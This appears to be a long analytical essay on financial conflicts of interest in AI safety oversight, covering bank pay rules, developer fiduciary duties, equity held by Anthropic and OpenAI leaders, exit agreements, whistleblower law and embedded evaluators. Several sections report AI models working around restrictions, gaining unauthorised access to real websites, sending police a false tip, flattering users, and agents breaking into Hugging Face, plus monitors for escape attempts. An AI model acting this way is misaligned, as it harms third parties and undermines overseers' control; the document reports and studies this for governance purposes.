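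This history is good evidence of why lawmakers changed their minds, since they explained their reasons in debates and reports. It is weaker evidence that salaries made officials do their jobs better, because legislatures were also professionalising the civil service and raising more tax, and nobody assigned counties to salaries or fees at random. Salaries also brought back the problem that fees had solved, because a salaried official can save effort by not looking for violations.

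### How banks pay their control staff

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, issued its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. One principle covers employees who check their own colleagues. It requires staff in financial and risk control to be independent, have enough authority, and receive pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. Their pay must also reflect the importance of their role, so a bank that underpays them does not comply.

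The EU made this binding, and its Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 adds that control staff must earn their bonuses by meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business they control performs. Suppose a risk officer reviews loans for a mortgage department and will receive a $30,000 bonus if the department makes $10 million. Rejecting one large loan near the end of the year could cost the officer the whole bonus. Under the EU rule, the bonus might instead depend on completing reviews on time and finding problems that later checks confirm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests some caution about the first measure, because an officer rewarded for punctual reviews may do superficial ones.

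The rule separates control staff's pay from the department they check, but not from the bank as a whole. EU law generally requires large banks to pay senior staff, including the heads of control functions, at least half of their bonuses in shares or similar instruments. At a bank with many lines of business, the remaining conflict may be small. If a risk officer owns $100,000 of shares and stops a product that accounts for 1 per cent of the bank's value, the loss is about $1,000. At an AI developer whose latest model accounts for 60 per cent of the company's value, a safety officer with the same holding could lose $60,000 by stopping it. An AI company could therefore copy the bank rule and still leave its safety staff with a large stake in the product they review. To remove that stake, their pay would have to be independent of the company's value, which is a much bigger departure from how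 technology firms pay people.

The effect of this rule on its own is unclear. It came with delayed payment, limits on bonuses and higher capital requirements, so a fall in risky lending could have come from any of them. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of risk officers did not test independent pay separately either.

### Developers as fiduciaries of their users

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers owe fiduciary duties to people who use their assistants over long periods. A developer controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot inspect these choices, but they come to rely on them as they share personal information and build routines around the assistant. Because similar imbalances exist in ordinary employment, which is not a fiduciary relationship, Lange also requires that the developer have undertaken to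 act for the user. The undertaking need not be in a contract, because an assistant designed to seem attentive and concerned for the user's interests already invites that kind of reliance.

Lange derives four duties from this relationship, and loyalty is the one that concerns pay. A company that earns more when people keep using its assistant may train it to flatter them. Lange separates the measures that a company might use in training:

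- **Signals of real benefit to the user.** These create no conflict, because improving them is what loyalty requires.
- **User satisfaction.** This is an imperfect guide to a person's interests, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows about a flaw and leaves it uncorrected to avoid losing engagement.
- **Engagement tied to revenue.** This creates a direct conflict, because it connects decisions about users to the company's own gain.

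As in *Keech*, a breach of the duty does not require harm. Lange holds that the developer breaches it by making judgments while it has a conflict of interest, even if the user does well.

Lange applies a three-step test to such conflicts. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict so that it no longer affects the judgement. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange suggests neutralising a conflict by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, having independent reviewers check the training, recording why the company made each decision, and making identifiable people responsible for each decision.

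Suppose a company has one million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and switching to a less flattering version of its assistant would lose 2 per cent of them, costing it $400,000 a month. The company could eliminate the conflict only if its revenue no longer depended on subscriptions, perhaps through public funding. It could try to neutralise the conflict by giving the decision to a team with no subscription target, but that team would still work for a company that needs the money, as Monroeville's mayor worked for a village that needed the fines. An outside reviewer with the power to block the old version would be a stronger safeguard.

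Lange thinks that the conflict is harder to neutralise for AI assistants than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a company may train an assistant directly on engagement, and the influence of that training is hard to remove with current methods. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, since the Indian loan officers rated the same loans as less risky when their pay was more permissive. Still, a bank can change an officer's pay and expect different decisions, while a developer that changes its business model may also have to retrain the assistant.

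The test leaves open who decides that neutralising has failed. A developer will rarely conclude that its own safeguards do not work and that it must give up the product. Lange presents the duties as standards for how companies should organise themselves, not as grounds for a lawsuit or a replacement for regulation. He acknowledges that critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries doubted that such duties could be enforced at that scale and worried that the fiduciary label would be used to resist stronger measures.

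Lange's duties also protect users more than outsiders. A developer may change an assistant to prevent abuse or protect third parties without breaching its duty to users, but it owes those third parties no duty. If an assistant loyally helps its user defraud someone, oversight was too lenient, yet the duties don't cover the victim. The three-step test could still help with that problem if the overseer owed its judgement to the public. A commission for approving a model is easy to eliminate. Shares are harder, because an employee may be unable to sell them, but the company can give the decision to someone who owns none. If everyone able to judge the model has a large stake in its release, the third step would mean not releasing it.

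### An AI agent with a guardian

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) contrasts owning an AI agent with being its guardian. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, as it finds useful. A company, for example, can sign contracts and appear in court but cannot vote. An AI agent could likewise have some legal duties without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious.

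Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

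The other example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it, but does not claim that it is conscious. Two people act on the river's behalf, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Their purpose is to serve the river's health, which doesn't require anyone to know what the river wants.

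An owner can normally keep everything an AI agent earns. A guardian is a fiduciary, so the no-profit rule would bar the guardian from keeping any of it without authority. For example, a court might appoint a guardian for an agent that sells $100,000 of bookkeeping a year to small businesses and spends $40,000 on computing. The court could authorise a fee of 10 per cent of revenue, or $10,000, and order the remaining $50,000 to go into a reserve. Even if the agent has no interests of its own, the guardian can owe duties to the customers and anyone else the agent might harm. The court could define the guardianship's purpose as keeping the agent lawful, paying its debts, and shutting it down if it becomes too dangerous.

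The share of revenue would encourage the guardian to be lenient. Suppose that testing the agent properly requires taking it offline for a tenth of the year, and that the tests reduce the annual chance of a $1 million error by 2 percentage points. Testing is worthwhile because it costs $10,000 in lost revenue and prevents $20,000 of expected harm. But the guardian loses $1,000 in fees and, if not liable for errors, saves little by preventing one. A serious error might lead a court to shut down the agent and end the guardian's fees, but a 2 per cent chance of losing three years of fees, or $30,000, is an expected loss of only $600.

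An owner could be a more careful overseer than a guardian here. An owner with $600,000 of other assets would lose the full $10,000 by testing, but would avoid an expected loss of $12,000 if a court could take those assets. Replacing an owner with a guardian could therefore make oversight more lenient, unless the guardian is also liable for harm or has pay that does not depend on revenue. The result reverses for an owner with few assets, or one whose liability is limited to a company with no money.

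Extraction is possible even if nobody can wrong the agent itself. If the guardian took 40 per cent instead of 10, only $20,000 a year would go into the reserve. After five years without a claim, the reserve would hold $100,000 instead of $250,000. A customer who then won $200,000 in damages would receive half instead of the full amount. This overcharging harms the people who might need the reserve, so a court can object to it without deciding whether an AI system can be exploited.

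The agent's agreement should not be enough to authorise a higher fee, because the guardian might be able to rewrite its instructions until it agreed. A court or a statute would have to set the fee, and a court could compare it with the work involved, as American courts do for trustees. With a flat fee of $10,000 a year per agent, the guardian would not immediately lose income by testing an agent. But a flat fee would also reward taking on too many agents, as the caps on fees for managing people's benefits do. Guardians could take on many more agents than they did human wards, because AI agents are easy to copy. A guardian with 500 agents would collect $5 million a year and might not examine any of them closely.

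Some safeguards from guardianship would probably work better for an AI agent than for a person. A bank could hold the reserve in a blocked account, and the agent would have no urgent medical needs while it waited for a judge to approve a withdrawal. Auditors could check every payment, since almost all of an agent's business would be electronic. But a guardian who controls the agent might also be able to alter its records, so the bank or another third party would need to keep a copy that the guardian could not change.

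## AI developers supervising the systems they sell

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks of Anthropic's models are acceptable, and each owns more than 1 per cent of the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. By Lichtenberg's count, McCandlish holds about 231.8 million shares, slightly fewer than Amodei. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that price, McCandlish's holding is worth about $19 billion and Amodei's about $20 billion, before the cost of exercising their options. A 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost McCandlish about $190 million.

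McCandlish is also Anthropic's chief architect, which suggests that he helps build the models whose risks he assesses. EU banking rules would not let a head of trading also run risk control.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If McCandlish keeps that promise, a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost him personally about $38 million, and the causes he supports would bear the rest of the loss. The pledge weakens the founders’ personal financial motive, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

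### Who can overrule Anthropic's executives

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose disinterested trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors, had four members and one empty seat in late October 2026. The members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members probably have to rely on people who own Anthropic shares to tell them what a new model can do.

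The co-founders have a separate source of power through a company they jointly own. It holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The co-founders can keep this power after giving away nearly all their ordinary shares. Employees also receive a class of stock with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, people with a large stake in Anthropic's sales could overrule the people without one.

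As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This protects directors legally if they choose to delay a release at great expense. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. Someone harmed by a model could sue for damages, but could not force the board to weigh their interests differently.

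### OpenAI's foundation and its staff

The non-profit that controls OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, has a financial stake in the company. *Built to benefit everyone* and *Our structure* describe the arrangement after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The foundation appoints the company's directors and, at the time of the restructuring, owned about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation's directors do not personally profit if the stake rises in value, but a 1 per cent fall would leave the foundation with $1.3 billion less for its charitable work. Monroeville's mayor was in a similar position because his village needed the fines. Anthropic's trust does not have this conflict.

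Delaware's attorney general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own criteria, and the committee's chairman does not sit on the company's board. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholder returns. However, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they had to ignore profit on safety questions but weigh it in other decisions.

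OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he received none in the restructuring. Many of its employees own shares, and in October 2025 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion worth at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

| Who | Power over a model | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether its risks are acceptable and whether to proceed | About $20 billion and $19 billion of shares at the offer price |
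| Anthropic's trustees | Elect most of the directors | None through the trust |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters | Roughly 10% of the company between them |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Runs the company | No shares from the 2025 restructuring |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Appoint the company's directors; a committee can halt a release | None from the foundation's shares, but it owned about 26% in 2025 |

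A board's formal power may have little effect if employees oppose its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, most of whom had no equity, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. But many also admired him, and the directors gave them almost no explanation, so the revolt might have happened even without the share sale.

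### The OpenAI exit agreements

Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from saying that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

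Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and that senior executives, including Altman, had signed. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. In June it said that former staff could take part in future share sales on the same terms as current staff. These sales were one of the few ways they could turn shares in a private company into cash. In October OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns.

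In Tirole's model, a worker pays the supervisor to hide evidence. OpenAI could discourage criticism more cheaply, by threatening to take back pay it had already given. An employee whose vested equity was worth $2 million at the time would have had to value speaking out at more than that. Overcautious lawyers might have written the clause without thinking about safety, and Altman may have signed papers he had not read. Those possibilities would affect how much blame he deserves, but a former employee deciding whether to warn the public faced the same loss either way. Nobody knows how many warnings the agreements prevented.

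### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet it in two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it.

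METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how staff used the models, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered that figure more likely too high than too low. It added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

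METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found that the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold already, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

In October, METR also published a broader assessment of the pace. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that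 AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted report.

On 2 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Anthropic did not name those models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

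### Whether pay explains the August wording

Measurement error is a good explanation for the estimate, because nobody can tell 1.97 from 2 when the plausible range is 1.1 to 2.9. But it hardly explains the public wording, since the private version shows that Anthropic knew the factor might exceed two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish defended the redactions on similar grounds, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Protecting such information is a reasonable motive for withholding training data and forecasts. It is a less convincing one for leaving out that exceeding a factor of two was plausible, since knowing this would hardly help a rival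 build a better model.

Financial interests could have pushed the wording in either direction. Meeting the threshold brings extra work and may alarm regulators, so Anthropic had a reason to report a lower number. But it was also about to sell shares, and investors might pay more for a company whose research was accelerating. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it was nine days from going public and was legally liable to investors for misleading statements in its prospectus. That liability may have encouraged candour, or the company may simply have finished its analysis.

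A developer that keeps its methods secret from rivals protects its lead and the value of its executives' shares. McCandlish may sincerely believe that publishing the evidence would speed up a dangerous race, but he would also lose money if a rival caught up. Because the evidence is redacted, readers cannot judge whether the secrecy was necessary.

Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic's November statement is some evidence against this, because the company declared the threshold met based on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer results.

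### Actions on real websites and a false police tip

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

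In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic reported further incidents in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

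Philadelphia police took one of these incidents more seriously. On 18 July, a Claude model submitted false information through a police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam and does not seem to have diverted any detectives, but the police still called the delay unacceptable.

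Ordinary error explains this case well. Anthropic could not report an incident it had not noticed, and admitting to a false tip in July would have done it very little harm. It published its account 17 days before it filed to sell shares, when it had an obvious reason to avoid embarrassment. However, lawyers preparing a share sale may also insist on disclosure.

Pay could also have had a less direct effect, by influencing how much effort the company put into checking. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would suggest, staff rewarded for finished models may neglect to read the records of old tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August risk report disclosed a similar lapse, an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous material) that the company had not noticed earlier. But people at a charity or a government laboratory also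 put off dull checks when they are busy, so haste would explain both lapses about as well as equity does.

Anthropic has since added automatic checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This makes oversight less dependent on someone finding time to look, as long as somebody responds to the alerts.

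### When developers bore a cost

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began to reverse it three days later. In its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

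The American loan officers whose bank paid them by volume made much the same mistake. But OpenAI did not say in its account that anyone's pay depended on the launch, and a company can trust numbers too much simply because they are numbers. The reversal was also easy because the earlier version was still available.

Anthropic took a larger risk in its dispute with the US Defense Department. In early 2026 it refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This endangered a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened sales to other customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described the dispute as unresolved in June. The contract was worth only about 1 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter. The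 refusal may also have helped the company recruit staff and attract customers who shared its views. But nobody could have been sure of that in advance, and executives who cared only about the share price would probably have looked harder for a compromise.

Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November, is potentially the most expensive of these decisions. The announcement came 20 days after the company said it had met its threshold and 11 days after its shares began trading, when its executives had billions of dollars at stake. This counts against the view that people with large holdings will never halt releases. The cost depends on how long the pause lasts and whether competitors use the time to catch up.

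### Whether shares make staff more careful

Developers can argue that equity makes their staff more careful about safety, because employees who own shares would lose their savings if a disaster ruined the company, while someone on a fixed salary could find another job. This argument is sound for any harm that the company would have to pay for, such as a security breach that drove away customers.

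Owning shares gives a founder less reason to delay a risky model as more of the harm falls on people who cannot make the company pay. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $5 billion and society nothing more, while releasing the model now carries a 50 per cent chance of a fault that does $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer should wait. A founder with 1.4 per cent of the shares would lose $70 million from the delay. If courts made the company pay for all the harm, the founder would lose $140 million on average by releasing the model and would do better to wait. If the company had to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the founder's expected loss would be $14 million, and the founder would do better to release it.

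How much owning equity motivates people to be careful depends heavily on liability law. A court can usually work out who should pay for a data breach, but it may never establish which model helped someone design a weapon, or how much a false rumour spread by thousands of copies of a chatbot harmed each person who believed it.

The form of the equity also matters, because a stock option gains value when the share price rises, but its holder can lose no more than the option is worth. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found more product safety problems at companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options. The link was weaker for founders and for executives who had been in the job longer. The study was not about AI, and the options may not have caused the problems, since companies that want to take risks may both hire bold executives and pay them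 in options. Anthropic's co-founders would also be poor examples, because options make up only about 1 per cent of each one's holding, so they would bear almost all of the loss if the share price fell.

People who sell their shares before a fault comes to light avoid the loss. The October filing listed all seven co-founders as possible sellers but left the amounts blank. Making staff hold their shares for longer would keep them exposed to such losses, but the Indian loan officers were less careful when the experiment delayed their pay. A ten-year holding rule might therefore have little effect on the decisions staff make now.

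These cases cannot isolate the effect of equity, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their leaders, products, investors and history as well as in who owns shares. Altman had no equity, and OpenAI still produced the exit agreements and launched the flattering update, so having a chief executive without shares is not enough to prevent such decisions. He also had other things to gain from the company's success, such as influence and reputation. A better test would privately ask employees doing the same safety work at one developer to assess the same risky model, then compare the answers of those who had happened to sell most of their shares earlier with the answers of those who had not.

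### Separate reporting and different pay

A developer could start by assigning risk assessment to people who don't build or sell the models. At Anthropic, that would mean a Responsible Scaling Officer who was not also chief architect and who could take a disagreement with the chief executive directly to the trustees. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks offers some support for giving such an officer high status. But an officer who still owned $19 billion of shares would have much the same conflict of interest.

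Ending bonuses for launches would remove the most immediate temptation but, like the EU's rule for banks, would leave staff with their shares. The developer could instead pay safety staff in cash rather than stock, or in a fund that holds shares in many companies. If 200 people each gave up $1 million of stock a year, replacing it would cost $200 million, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, so it can afford that. Staff would still own the shares they had already received unless they sold them. Staff without a stake would also have less financial reason to look hard, as the calculation of the cost of investigating showed, so the developer would need to check their work.

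Part of Anthropic's response to meeting its threshold could make such checks easier. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people as well as models, which it calls "eyes on everything". A second reviewer could use these records to see which warnings an executive had received before approving a model. But the monitoring might also frighten an employee who was thinking of reporting that executive.

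### Whistleblower protection in California

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees who report dangers at frontier AI developers. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids it, so an agreement like OpenAI's could no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from making such a report.

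An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The developer must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer must not share it with that person.

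The protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A false police tip would fall far below that threshold, and an engineer outside the safety team who notices a fault may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law offers some further protection, but it mainly covers people who report a suspected breach of the law, and releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

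SB 53 also offers no reward, so a whistleblower can still expect to lose money. An employee with $3 million of unvested shares who resigns after making a report normally forfeits them, and if the employee stays, the report may lower their value. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases, so someone who exposed a misleading statement about safety in a prospectus could receive an award. But these awards are for reporting that investors were deceived, and would not cover a report that a developer had endangered the public while telling its investors the truth.

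## Outside evaluators chosen and paid by AI developers

Outside evaluators usually work under private contracts. Whether or not the developer pays, it normally picks the evaluator, decides which models and records the evaluator can examine, and reads the report before publication.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it evaluates models and wants access during development, but the timing of the behaviour supports the argument.

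Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with nearly the access of an employee, which lets them see more but may make them less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, since nobody can get through a million documents. But he also said that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

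### Four ties to the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, neither of which was available.

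By comparison, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An average of $200 million a year is more than 300 times that, though it will pay for much more than one audit. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a quarrel with Anthropic could put more than the evaluation work at risk. But Accenture has many other clients, so by DeAngelo's reasoning about auditors, losing one would hurt it less than it would hurt a small specialist.

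An evaluator who owns the developer's shares loses money when an unfavorable report lowers the share price. This is the easiest conflict to remove, because the evaluator can usually sell the shares or let a colleague do the work. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

**Hopes of a job.** Few people know how to evaluate frontier AI, and developers want to hire many of them. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and a developer might offer $800,000. If a friendly report raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, the report would be worth $60,000 a year in expected pay to the evaluator. The hope of a job could also make an evaluator more thorough, because finding a fault that everyone else missed is a good way to impress an employer.

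Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine the next model. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is not accepting payment for its first embedded evaluation at OpenAI, which lasts six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI will therefore know what Transluce found in the first evaluation when it decides how much access to allow for the second. Transluce's position resembles that of an auditor who takes a first job at a loss in the hope of keeping the client.

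Donations can replace developers' fees, but evaluators still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. This is true even of METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's record suggests that this dependence does not always stop an evaluator from criticizing developers. It found fault with Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and Anthropic gave it deeper access the same year. But METR is well known, so a developer that shut it out would attract attention, and a smaller evaluator might have less protection.

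### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding evaluators at AI developers and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies attached conditions. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for evaluators included time to fix problems before publication.

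In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The companies feared that people working inside one developer would take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

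Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

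The story relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. A right to approve a new firm's report is a form of editorial control, even if temporary. That right also applies to the evaluators who most need the developer's goodwill, because new firms have no track record to show other clients.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, since a description of how a company trains its best model could save a rival months of work. But another person told Reuters that the same description may be necessary to judge the model's risks. Suppose an evaluator finds that a training method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. The developer could let the report state this conclusion but redact everything about the method. It would have kept its promise not to suppress an unfavourable finding, but readers would have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic's redactions left readers of METR's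 November assessment in much the same position.

An evaluator can at least tell readers how much the redactions in its report matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement reveals no secrets, but evaluators can make it only if their contracts allow it.

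### The embedded evaluations of late 2026

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR has six people there and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

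| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Employee-like access; no veto on publication |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say |
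| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing published on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some |

Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

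Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If that model deceived its testers and the released models did not, the public report would leave out the deception. The committee would learn about it and could halt a release. Outsiders would then depend on the committee, whose foundation owns a large part of OpenAI.

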